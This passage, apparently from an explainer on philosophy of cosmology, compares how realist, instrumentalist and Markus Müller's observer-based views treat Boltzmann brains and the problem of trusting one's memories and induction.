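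The three views differ most clearly on Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form from randomly moving matter, complete with false memories of a life on Earth. Some cosmological models imply that such brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones, perhaps by a factor of $10^{100}$. A realist who treats every brain with the same memories as equally likely to be his own would have to conclude that his past observations, including those that supported the cosmological model, were almost certainly illusions. Müller denies that "Am I a Boltzmann brain?" has an answer, since the same self state occurs in both kinds of brain. In his view, an observer can still ask what will happen next, and induction from a lifetime of orderly memories predicts another ordinary day. An instrumentalist can make the same forecast without treating induction as a law of nature.
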